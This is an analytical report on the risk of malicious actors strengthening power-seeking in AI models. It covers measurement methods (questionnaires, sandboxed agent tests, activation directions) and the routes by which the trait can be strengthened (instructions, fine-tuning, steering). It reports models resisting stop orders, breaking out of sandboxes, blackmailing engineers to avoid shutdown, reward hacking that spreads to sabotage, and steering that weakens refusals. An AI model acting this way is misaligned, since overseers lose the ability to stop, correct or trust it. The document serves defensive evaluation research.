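The sceptics' point about reliability is another reason most attackers would not want a power-seeking AI. It applies less to cults and nihilistic individuals who seek mass casualties and have no supporters to protect. CSIS considers them a bigger biological weapons threat than political terrorists.

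Much depends on what AI companies do, although most of this debate is about terrorists' habits. In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Juelich, Stephen Casper and others. The paper imagines that terrorists have already carried out a major attack using AI for cyber, biological or chemical purposes, and examines how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors of their models and governments might have contributed to it. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

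Imagining an attack is not evidence that one is likely, but the focus on mistakes by developers and distributors addresses something the sceptics leave out. They argue from how terrorists have behaved with the technology available to them, and a company that publishes a model's weights changes what is available to every group at once, including groups that would never have developed anything themselves.

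### How far this is from retraining a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. To strengthen such a model's power-seeking, a group would need its weights, computers powerful enough to train and run it, people who know how to train it, and a way to check that the training had changed the intended disposition without ruining the model's abilities. An agent meant to last would also need a steady supply of accounts and servers.

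No terrorist group has publicly shown that it can do all this. The evidence differs from one requirement to the next:

| What a group needs | What terrorist groups have shown |
|---|---|
| The weights of a capable model | Anyone can download open-weight models, some of them very large. No public evidence shows a terrorist group holding the weights of a leading closed model. |
| Computers to train and run it | Boko Haram's members used chatbots that ran on companies' machines. No public evidence shows a group training a large model on its own or rented hardware. |
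| Skill in training models | Boko Haram's AI units can question chatbots and get round some safeguards. CSIS finds that members of terrorist groups are not usually elite scientists or engineers. |
| A way to test the result | No public evidence shows a group measuring a model's dispositions. |
| The means to keep an agent running | Islamic State supporters maintain their own forums and chat platform, as Broekaert and Clarke report. No public evidence shows them running an autonomous agent for long. |

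The weights are the easiest requirement to meet if the group accepts an open model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3. Hadley cites a British and American government evaluation in which Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. A group that downloaded Kimi K3 would have had a powerful model, though one well behind the leading systems at cyberattacks.

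Hardware is a more serious obstacle. Even at four bits per weight, running a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes 1.4 terabytes of memory, the combined capacity of more than forty high-end home graphics cards. Training takes considerably more. But a group with money can rent machines. Hadley calls size a logistics barrier rather than a safety property, since it disappears once somebody with the means runs the model for others. For a group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo was, the cost of computing would probably matter less than finding a supplier that asked no questions.

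Skill is probably what these groups lack most. A group that has learned to get a chatbot to answer forbidden questions has made little progress towards training a model with trillions of weights. Expertise in such groups is also fragile. Broekaert and Clarke describe how Islamic State's vehicle bombs deteriorated towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had been killed. A group with only two or three people who could train a model might lose the ability just as suddenly.

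*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) finds strong evidence that fighting skills pass from wars to terrorist groups, but has not yet observed AI capabilities spreading this way. Islamic State's reported training of Boko Haram commanders suggests that at least knowledge of how to use AI already passes between groups. AI may also help teach these skills. A chatbot that can diagnose a jammed weapon can often diagnose a failing program, but nobody has shown that it could guide a terrorist group through retraining a large model.

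A group could avoid most of these difficulties if someone else did the training. The two models without safeguards in Tech Against Terrorism's July test came from outsiders who had altered them and put them online for anyone to download, so their users didn't need to know how to train a model. If someone published a model with strengthened power-seeking in the same way, a terrorist group would need only the hardware and the modest skill to run it. Many more groups might therefore one day use such a model than could make one.

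## How to measure whether a model seeks power

A published model with strengthened power-seeking would have the same file size as the original model and would probably answer most requests in the same way. To tell the two apart, a defender can ask the model questions, watch it work or read its internal activity. Any of these methods can miss an altered model or wrongly flag a harmless one.

### Questionnaires and judged answers

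The simplest test is to give the model a questionnaire. In 2022 Perez and colleagues published a large collection of questionnaires about the behaviour and attitudes of language models, including their interest in power. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses 36 of them, each with 1,000 questions. Each question has two answers, one of which matches the behaviour being measured. For example, one question on impatience offers $10 now or $100 after a week. The more often the model picks the matching answer, the higher it scores.

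A choice between two letters is easy to score, but it carries little information and does not show why the model chose its answer. Braun also cites findings that models favour certain answers, such as A over B, whatever the question. A tester can offset this bias by switching the order of the answers.

Researchers now often let the model reply in its own words and have a second model, called a judge, score the reply. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, collected open-ended replies to Perez's questions, which they consider closer to realistic behaviour than multiple choice, and scored them from 0 to 10. *Cortex* (2026) uses a scale of 1 to 4 and scores fluency separately, which helps because a badly damaged model may produce text too incoherent to score for power-seeking.

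Scores from different studies are hard to compare because the studies use different scales and measure different things. The judge in *Cortex* looks for a desire to become more powerful, but also for an acknowledgement that power over people or decisions is valuable, which a model could give without being disposed to seek power. Other tests with similar names measure a different behaviour. *PowerBench* (2026), for example, measures how much a model helps users who want to shift power, and a model that helps with a coup may not seek power for itself.

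A more serious problem is that what a model says it wants may not predict what it does. Developers train chatbots in how to answer questions about themselves, so a model may deny any interest in power only because it was trained to. That training may not carry over to a long technical task in which nobody mentions power and an extra permission is just a convenient next step. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) says that prompting a model reveals "only surface compliance" on a given input. Because the questionnaires are public, a malicious actor could train an altered model to keep giving the original's answers. A model may also talk about power but do little to get it, as ChaosGPT did.

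A sharp rise in a model's questionnaire score deserves investigation, because a careless attacker may not have hidden the change. An unchanged score is much weaker evidence that no one has strengthened the model's power-seeking.

### Games and simulated work

To measure action, researchers first turned to games. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023, consists of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes, and labels on the available actions record their effects. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, explain that it counts four sources of power, which are physical energy, money, influence on other characters' well-being and social influence. An agent's power score is the average total over k playthroughs:

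Power = (1/k) × Σ (energy + money + well-being + social influence)

Mujtaba and colleagues tested several agents on ten of the games, setting the power score of an agent that acts at random to 100. An agent trained only to win scored 164 for power and earned 29.7 game points, compared with 12.0 for the random agent. Another agent, penalised during training for harmful and power-seeking actions, earned 27.7 points with a power score of only 106. The first agent therefore needed little of its extra power to earn its points. The power score alone cannot show this, because it counts every gain in power, including those the game requires.

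A low score can mislead too. An agent built on Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta, scored only 101 for power, but it also earned only 12.8 points, barely better than chance. It may have been too weak to gather power. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly reports that some models misunderstood a game about whether an agent allows people to interrupt it, and got high safety scores as a result.

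Newer tests give agents realistic work. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven leading models administer a Linux computer inside a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. The models could complete every task without seeking power, but they had opportunities to take more than they needed. A model asked to set up secure remote login, for instance, might also give itself a permanent way back in. A judge looked for self-preservation, growing autonomy, resource gathering, unauthorised changes to the environment and concealment.

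The judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks. Human reviewers rejected 11 of those flags, leaving 40, or 1.4% of tasks. The corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 5.56%. Threatening to terminate the models if they failed too many tests did not raise the overall rate, although Claude Opus 4.6 openly went back to repair earlier work when its pass rate fell too low.

Azarm and colleagues also ran a positive control, a case where the test should find power-seeking. They explicitly told a model to acquire privileges and persist despite termination signals, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. This is good evidence that the judge detects blatant power-seeking, but a malicious actor may have trained a model to seek power more subtly.

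The check for missed cases was weaker. Reviewers agreed with the judge on every unflagged task they sampled, and the study then assumed that all 2,749 unflagged tasks were harmless. If the reviewers had read 100 of them, for example, and found no mistakes, as many as 3% of the unflagged tasks could still plausibly be missed cases. That is about 80 tasks, twice as many as the study confirmed.

The highest and lowest rates both need interpretation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, partly because it began tasks that nobody had assigned yet, which Azarm and colleagues attribute to hallucination. Grok 4 Fast had a rate of zero, but it tended to give up on hard tasks after four or five steps. Across all the models, the judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 steps but only 1.0% of those that took five or fewer, so a test made up of easy tasks would have found very little.

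The published rates also leave out refusals to abandon a task when ordered to, the behaviour that bears most directly on loss of control. Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals separately, as resistance to goal modification. While the models were working, the researchers sent them a security alert, with the correct code, ordering them to abandon their task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs.

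The models gave reasons for refusing. Opus argued that the alert was a trick because it came in a user message rather than a system message. An agent that obeyed every message claiming authority would be easy to hijack, but an agent that ignores a genuine order to stop has kept its freedom from interference, whatever its reason. A defender should therefore report these refusals next to the power-seeking rate, and check whether the agent had a reliable way to recognise a genuine order.

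### What sandbox violations reveal

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it also reported how often models in a deliberately weakened sandbox used credentials or files from outside it. The rate was 3.1% of scenarios for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The difference between the two newer models is too small to mean much.

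These figures are only a partial sign of power-seeking, because a model may cross a boundary just to finish its assigned task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. This was a serious failure, but the model was pursuing the goal it was given, and the count doesn't show whether it would have kept any of the access it gained.

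A model can also seek power while staying within its permissions. For example, an agent with authority over a company's cloud account could rent more servers than it needs. To distinguish power-seeking from overzealous work, testers need to watch what the model does after it finishes the task, such as whether it discards a borrowed password or stores it for later. Both would count equally in Anthropic's figures.

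Models also often suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that internal readings linked this suspicion to a choice the model made in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. If an altered model behaves well only when it suspects a test, watching it work may never reveal the alteration.

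### Reading a model's internal activity

A model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, which is roughly a word or part of one. The version of Llama 2 that Braun studied has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. These numbers are the model's activity and vary with the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one request to the next.

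An activation direction is a pattern in this activity that tracks a trait. To find one, researchers record a layer's activity on examples that show the trait and on examples that don't. They average each group and subtract:

v = m₊ − m₋

Here m₊ is the mean activity on examples with the trait, m₋ is the mean on examples without it, and v is the direction. To score some new activity h, they project it onto v:

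score = (h · v) / |v|

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in h by the matching number in v and adds up the results. The bottom is the length of v.

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers. If m₊ is (4, 6) and m₋ is (1, 2), then v is (3, 4) and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the original model's average activity on a set of ordinary questions is (2, 2), its score is (2×3 + 2×4) / 5 = 2.8. If its average activity on the same questions is (3, 5) after fine-tuning, its score rises to (3×3 + 5×4) / 5 = 5.8. The examples without the trait average 2.2 and those with it average 7.2, so fine-tuning has moved the model from 12% to 72% of the way up that range.

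The same example shows how the method can fail. If fine-tuning had moved the activity to (6, −1) instead, the score would still be (6×3 − 1×4) / 5 = 2.8, even though the activity had changed a great deal. A projection doesn't measure changes at right angles to the direction. With 4,096 numbers instead of two, far more such changes are possible, so an altered model could seek power in a way that projecting onto the original direction doesn't detect.

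The result also depends on the examples. If the power-hungry examples are all rude, the direction will partly measure rudeness. Braun found that wording the examples differently produced different directions for the same behaviour. Directions worked more reliably when the pairs of examples differed in a consistent way and the two groups were well separated. Braun tested how well the directions changed a model's behaviour when added to its activity, not how well they measured that behaviour. A defender could still check for consistent differences and good separation, and reject directions that lack them.

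*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies the method to power-seeking. The researchers generated examples by instructing a model either to pursue influence or to defer to human oversight. They then used 115 neutral prompts, including simple technical questions, to measure how far fine-tuning shifted the model along the resulting direction. Neutral prompts are a sensible choice because an altered model is unlikely to recognise them as a test of power-seeking. However, they may fail to elicit a disposition that appears only when the model has an opportunity to gain power.

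### The audit of 53 traits

In July 2026 Zeng and colleagues used activation directions to examine 53 traits in two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A judge scored from 0 to 100 how strongly each model's replies expressed a trait, first in the model's normal state and then with the trait's direction added. The researchers called a trait natural if it started at 70 or above and rose by no more than 10, and steerable if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10. They called it intractable if it started low and barely rose, or if they couldn't obtain a usable direction.

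In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and five were intractable, not counting "evil", for which the model refused to produce examples.

Power-seeking was not among the 53 traits. The closest were "evil", "opportunistic" and "autonomous". The last two were natural in both models, as were the seven other traits related to work as an agent. A defender who treated a high autonomy score as evidence of tampering would therefore have suspected both models in their ordinary state. The relevant measure is how far a suspect model has moved from its own starting point.

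Because gpt-oss-20b refused to produce examples of "evil", the researchers had none to average. They eventually took a direction from a version of the model that an outsider had fine-tuned to be less restrained, and that direction also worked in the original model. So a defender who fails to find a power-seeking direction in a well-behaved model can't conclude that it has none.

Asking a model questions was a fairly good shortcut. Scoring its normal replies to 20 to 40 questions gave the same label as the full procedure for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b, with a small fraction of the work. But this agreement is partly to be expected, since both methods use the same starting score and the same judge. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, so it also graded its own replies. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they didn't compare their directions with random ones, which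 would have shown how much of the effect came from simply disturbing the model.

### What a before-and-after comparison should contain

There is no agreed normal level of power-seeking, so a defender should compare the suspect model with the original. The defender should test both with the same questions, tools, permissions and reasoning effort, and use the same judge, which should be neither of the two models. The defender should decide in advance which acts count as power-seeking, including refusals to stop, and have people review a sample of both the cases the judge passed and those it flagged.

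Testing two further versions of the original model makes the results easier to interpret. One is a copy that the defender has fine-tuned on harmless material. Almost any training shifts a model's scores a little, and testing this copy shows by how much. Testing several such copies would give an estimate of the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a test wrongly flags. The other version, a positive control, is the original model instructed to seek power inside a secure sandbox. If the test can't distinguish that from normal behaviour, it is unlikely to detect anything subtler.

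The agent tasks should be long and difficult, offer chances to gain more power than the work requires, and continue after the work is done. A defender needs roughly 760 independent tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in power-seeking from 1% of tasks to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level. Azarm and colleagues gave each model 400 tasks, in linked sequences of ten, which is enough to detect a large change but could easily miss one of this size. The defender should also record how many tasks each model completes, because a model damaged by fine-tuning may seem safer only because it gets less done.

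For the internal readings, the defender should apply the same directions at the same layers to both models, using neutral prompts and situations that offer power, and include random directions for comparison. The defender would also be wise to take a second power-seeking direction from the suspect model itself, in case the alteration changed how it represents the trait.

Finally, the comparison should record how often each model appears to suspect that it is being tested. If the suspect model does so more often than the original, its good behaviour is weaker evidence that it does not seek power. The defender should then repeat the tasks in a more realistic setting before clearing it.

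## How power-seeking can be strengthened in a trained model

Someone can make a trained model seek more power by instructing it to and giving it tools and an environment that encourage it. They can also fine-tune the model, either on examples of power-seeking or by rewarding it for seeking power. Or they can steer it, which means altering its internal activity while it runs. How much a defender finds by comparing the suspect model with the original depends on which method was used.

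| Route | Access needed | How long the change lasts | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and agent set-up | Ordinary use of the model | As long as the instructions and set-up stay in place | Strong in short tests, but the model may only be following orders |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a service through which the developer lets customers train the model | Until someone trains the model again, and every copy inherits it | Large changes in what some models say and almost none in others, with few tests of what they do |
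| Steering | The weights and control of the software that runs them | Only while that software keeps altering the activity | Clear changes in short tests, but many attempts fail or damage the model |

### Instructions and agent set-up

ChaosGPT's user needed only access to a model and a free program. A model may refuse instructions to seek power, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model, complied in a positive control that Azarm and colleagues ran. They also tested it without the instruction, so comparing the two sets of scores gives some idea of how large the instruction's effect was.

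When the model was told to seek power, its score for refusing to abandon a task rose from about 0.03 to 0.75. Its average power-seeking score rose much less, from 0.06 to 0.09. If that score is the share of tasks flagged, as it appears to be, the instructed model sought power in about one task in ten. Each run had ten tasks, so this was enough for the judge to flag all 40 runs. At the uninstructed rate of 6%, about 46% of runs would contain at least one flagged task if the flags were independent. The instruction worked, but it changed the model's behaviour less than the 40 flagged runs suggest.

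The change ends when someone deletes the instruction. But an agent can take its instructions with it when it copies itself, as Automaton's makers intend theirs to do.

A model's surroundings can also bring out harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes tests in which models passed sensitive information to competitors, often after being directly told not to do such things. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, note that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The scenarios were fictional, and Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use when it published the tests.

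*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), a review of such experiments, points out that the researchers went to great lengths to produce these results by removing every ethical option, presenting goals in a way that nudged the model, or telling it that a shutdown was imminent. The review concludes that none of the experiments shows a survival drive like an animal's. Like Omohundro, it explains that self-preservation can be a side effect of pursuing a goal.

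A malicious actor can arrange an agent's surroundings to put pressure on it as deliberately as a researcher can. But the actor would have to maintain that pressure outside the laboratory, where the agent will often have an easier way to do its task than blackmail.

Even a change of role can affect a model's advice. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model performance figures for an existing AI system and a proposed replacement. The model plays the existing system in one version of the test and the replacement in the other. The test counts how often the model recommends keeping the existing system when it plays that system, but replacing it when it plays the replacement. This bias was strongest when the two systems' performance differed by less than 2%, so the figures gave the least reason to prefer either one. A model might show the same bias because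 it takes its role to be arguing for one side, so the test is better evidence that roles affect advice than that models want to survive.

### What a training step does

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effects remain after the instructions are removed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how an agent learns from rewards. The agent chooses an action, its environment returns a new situation and a reward, and the agent adjusts its policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action. When the agent is a language model, its weights determine the policy.

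In the simplest version, a training step changes each weight w as follows:

new w = w + η × r × (∂ log p / ∂w)

Here p is the probability the model gave to its behaviour, r is the reward, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The last term measures how much a small increase in w would raise the logarithm of p. A positive reward therefore moves every weight in the direction that makes the same behaviour more likely, and a negative reward does the opposite. Training on examples follows the same rule, except that p is the probability of the example's text and r is always 1.

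Suppose a model has a single weight w and acts without asking its user with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). If w is −2, it acts alone 12% of the time. Each time it is rewarded for acting alone, training increases w by the learning rate times the reward times (1 − p). With a learning rate of 0.5 and a reward of 1, the first rewarded action raises w to −1.56 and p to 17%, and the second raises p to 24%.

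Now suppose the same weight also affects whether the model keeps a password it no longer needs, which it does with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁽ʷ⁻¹⁾). The two training steps raise this probability from 4.7% to 10.5%, although the training never involved a password. Large models have billions of weights, and most affect many behaviours, so training on one behaviour can easily change others.

Unlike examples, rewards can strengthen only behaviour that a model already produces at least occasionally, because a model earns a reward only for something it has done.

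### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case of training that spreads beyond its examples, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) adds that it expressed a desire for self-preservation and goals such as taking over the world. None of this was in the training examples. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

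On the 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance, 6% of answers were misaligned. The most quoted figure, about 20%, comes from eight questions that they picked afterwards because those questions showed interesting behaviour.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a comparison by Betley and colleagues that rules out the code itself as the cause of the broad misalignment. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the misalignment disappeared, so the model apparently learned from the purpose that the examples implied. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, a forum post, argues that a model infers from its training examples what kind of character it should be, then plays that character everywhere. The post also cites evidence that telling the model during training that the bad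 examples are bad can stop the misalignment from spreading.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also tests a mechanism that could explain this. Before any fine-tuning, the model's activity contained a small set of directions that four unrelated kinds of bad training data all drew on. When the researchers removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%. Together, these results are strong evidence that the directions cause the misalignment in the model they studied. On this account, narrow training makes the model express a bad character that it had already learned to represent.

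Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning shifted the model's activity in similar ways when it read training prompts and unrelated test prompts. The shifts were more similar where the two kinds of prompt had already overlapped. The model's activity beforehand also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions after fine-tuning. This suggests that part of a model's vulnerability exists before anyone tampers with it. Domingues and colleagues still consider the cause unsettled, because researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data.

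### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code and repeated the training with a second random seed.

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times. On a scale of 0 to 10, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points worse than its copies trained on secure code, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points worse. Both have more than 200 billion weights, and larger models were generally more susceptible (correlation of 0.67). Models that started out better aligned also lost more alignment.

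Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size when they fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 sets of examples each. They measured how far fine-tuning moved a model towards the worst possible score on each of eight harmful behaviours:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives a Δ of 0.5. The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Control models, trained on the same prompts with good answers, barely changed.

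These results conflict less than they seem. The largest model that Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion weights, so they could not check for a stronger effect above 200 billion. Insecure code caused no misalignment in their eight models on Betley's questions, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that such code mostly affects very large models. Other training data changed some small models a great deal, so a defender should not treat small size as protection.

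The two newest models in Domingues and colleagues' study changed least. Developers may have learned to make models more resistant, but the near-zero score for Qwen3.8-27B could also be due to the training method. The researchers used a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and in 48 of this model's 64 layers those weights did not reach the part that combines information from different words. A more thorough method might have changed the model more.

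A high misalignment score doesn't show that a model seeks power. Power-seeking is not among the eight behaviours that Domingues and colleagues measured. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on Betley's questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of these behaviours. Domingues and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that training on insecure code made models seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice made them give harmful recommendations. If this pattern holds generally, the kind of training data matters more for power-seeking than the overall amount of misalignment.

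### When a model learns to cheat

Training with rewards can produce a similar spread. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of a model trained on real coding tasks from the development of Claude. The researchers first taught the model about ways to cheat, and it then learned to earn rewards by cheating. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, so a defender who tested it only in chat would have missed the problem.

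Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, reproduced part of this result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. One reader pointed out that misalignment was rare on all but one of their tests and that the error bars were fairly wide. The spread from cheating to sabotage therefore seems real but dependent on how the model is trained and tested.

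Training a model to cheat can also lead it to talk about power. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* cites work by Taylor and colleagues (2025), who trained models to cheat on harmless tasks such as writing poetry. The models went on to fantasise about establishing dictatorships. This shows that the effects of training can spread far beyond the trained task, but a model can produce such fantasies without any of the skills needed to seize power.

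### What stopping early can prevent

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models at intervals during training and tested each copy for the narrow skill and broad misalignment. The models learned most of the task before they became broadly misaligned. In the seven training runs they analysed, the last copy without significant misalignment had learned 93% of the task on average (range 75% to 100%). They had no such copies of GPT-4o, but training it more gently removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the skill. They conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long and that developers can avoid it.

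Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment rose as training loss fell in most of their experiments. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts its training examples. They tried several training schedules on one model, and none produced clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss.

Both findings can be true, because a model may pass a test of a skill long before it has finished learning to imitate the examples. Stopping training at that point keeps most of the skill and avoids most of the misalignment. However, a model with "no significant misalignment" may still have some. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training one copy of Qwen3-235B early, but under hostile prompts it behaved much like the fully trained copy. Stopping early also worked less well for medical training, where it prevented a spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

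Stopping training early can help a company that wants to teach a model a narrow skill without causing wider misalignment, but it can't restrain a misuser, who decides how long to train. If the training examples show power-seeking, power-seeking is the narrow task, and the model may learn it well before any wider misalignment appears. Nobody has tested this directly, but the possibility is reason enough that defenders should look for power-seeking itself and not rely on abusive or dishonest behaviour as a warning sign.

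### Steering a model while it runs

Steering uses the same activation directions that can measure a trait. Instead of comparing the model's activity h with a direction v, the software adds a multiple of v to h while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α should weaken the trait. Suppose again that a layer produces only two numbers and that v is (3, 4). If the model's activity is (2, 2), its score is 2.8. Adding half of v changes the activity to (3.5, 4) and raises the score to (3.5×3 + 4×4) / 5 = 5.3. The later layers then process the altered numbers as if the earlier layers had produced them.

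The most relevant experiment concerns independence, which is related to power-seeking but distinct from it. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tried to steer five traits in an open-weight Qwen model: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, appetite for risk and deference. Yap tested the model in 50 short scenarios where it could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user for help.

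Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were requests for the user's help. With the autonomy direction added, this fell to 5%, and the share that ran code rose from zero to 48%. The average number of tool calls other than questions to the user rose from 0.3 to 2.1 per scenario. The entire project used about $250 of rented computing, so cost would stop few people who already had the weights.

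All five directions mainly affected the model's tendency to act independently instead of deferring to the user. Even the deference direction made the model ask for help less often. But the directions were almost at right angles to one another, so different internal changes led to similar behaviour.

Some of this agreement comes from how Yap measured the traits. The model counted as autonomous in any scenario where it asked the user nothing, even if it made no tool calls. The persistence and risk directions reduced requests for help without making the model do much else, so their high autonomy scores came partly from making it passive. Yap acknowledges that the autonomy and deference scores were opposites by design, but also found increases in two measures that did not depend on requests for help.

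Two of the five directions thus failed to steer the model as intended. The risk and tool-use directions predicted their traits about equally accurately, but only the tool-use direction led the model to take more action. A direction can therefore be useful for detecting a trait even if adding or removing it does little. Adding the autonomy direction only while the model wrote its answer had no measurable effect, which suggests that whether the model asks or acts is determined while it reads the request. Yap suggests that defenders could look for tampering at that stage.

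Steering can change specific actions as well as general tendencies. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering switched a model's choice to a target tool in 56% to 78% of the tool pairs tested, depending on the model, but was less reliable with realistic interfaces. Changing which tool an agent picks for one step is, however, much easier than changing its goal.

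### Why steering often fails

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering a model with prompting it to play a part. They tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, and power-seeking was among those where steering outperformed prompting by the most. They suggest that steering works well for general dispositions and poorly for roles that depend on knowledge, such as imitating Marie Curie.

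However, steering made the answers much worse. Across all the behaviours, the average score for answering the question fell to 44 out of 100, compared with about 80 for prompting, and coherence fell to 49, compared with about 88. Stronger steering strengthened a trait up to a point, then weakened it as the answers deteriorated. In Yap's experiment, too, the model stopped using tools when the steering was too strong. An agent that loses track of its task is unlikely to keep any power it gains.

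It is also hard to predict which directions will work. Bas and Novak found almost no relationship between how well separated the examples were and how well steering worked (a correlation of −0.05 across their 50 behaviours), whereas Braun found one. They measured separation differently, so both results may hold, but anyone who wants to steer a new trait still has to test whether it works. Bas and Novak also cite earlier work in which some directions had the opposite of the intended effect.

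Steering can also weaken a model's refusals. In August 2026 Li and Kasneci measured this cost in three models, using directions for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility, which is willingness to accept correction. They made harmful requests, most of them with techniques for getting round safeguards, and recorded how often each model complied. They then removed from each direction a single component that was weakening the model's refusals:

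| Model | Complied without steering | Complied with steering | Complied after removal of the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 2.3% |

The intended effect mostly remained after the removal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the power-seeking direction raised the score for power-seeking answers by 1.1 points out of 10 both before and after the removal.

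Li and Kasneci found that power-seeking answers and harmful compliance were largely separable, so a model that still refuses criminal requests may have become more inclined to seek power. This matters both to defenders and to people who steer models for legitimate reasons. Steering had a modest effect, even though Li and Kasneci had chosen power-seeking partly because it was one of the easiest behaviours to steer.

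### From talking about power to pursuing it

Many of these experiments measure only the text a model writes. Schreiber and Goldstein's 240 test prompts include 30 about power and control and 30 about self-preservation, but all 240 ask the model to complete a sentence. Bas and Novak and Li and Kasneci both had a judge score written answers. These results show only that tampering can make a model write text that expresses an interest in power.

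*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) comes closer to a direct test, because researchers fine-tuned a model to treat its own continued operation as worth preserving. They then tested it in 36 scenarios, each a conversation of up to eight turns, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for self-preservation.

In one scenario, the model worked on a university help desk during a move to a new account system. The user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident and said they didn't want a pitch. The model kept recommending that the university keep it available through the move, citing its accumulated experience. The judge gave this 8 out of 10, calling it clear advocacy but "not refusal or deception". The training had evidently carried over to a situation outside the examples. But the behaviour was more tiresome than dangerous, and the university could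 still have switched the model off.

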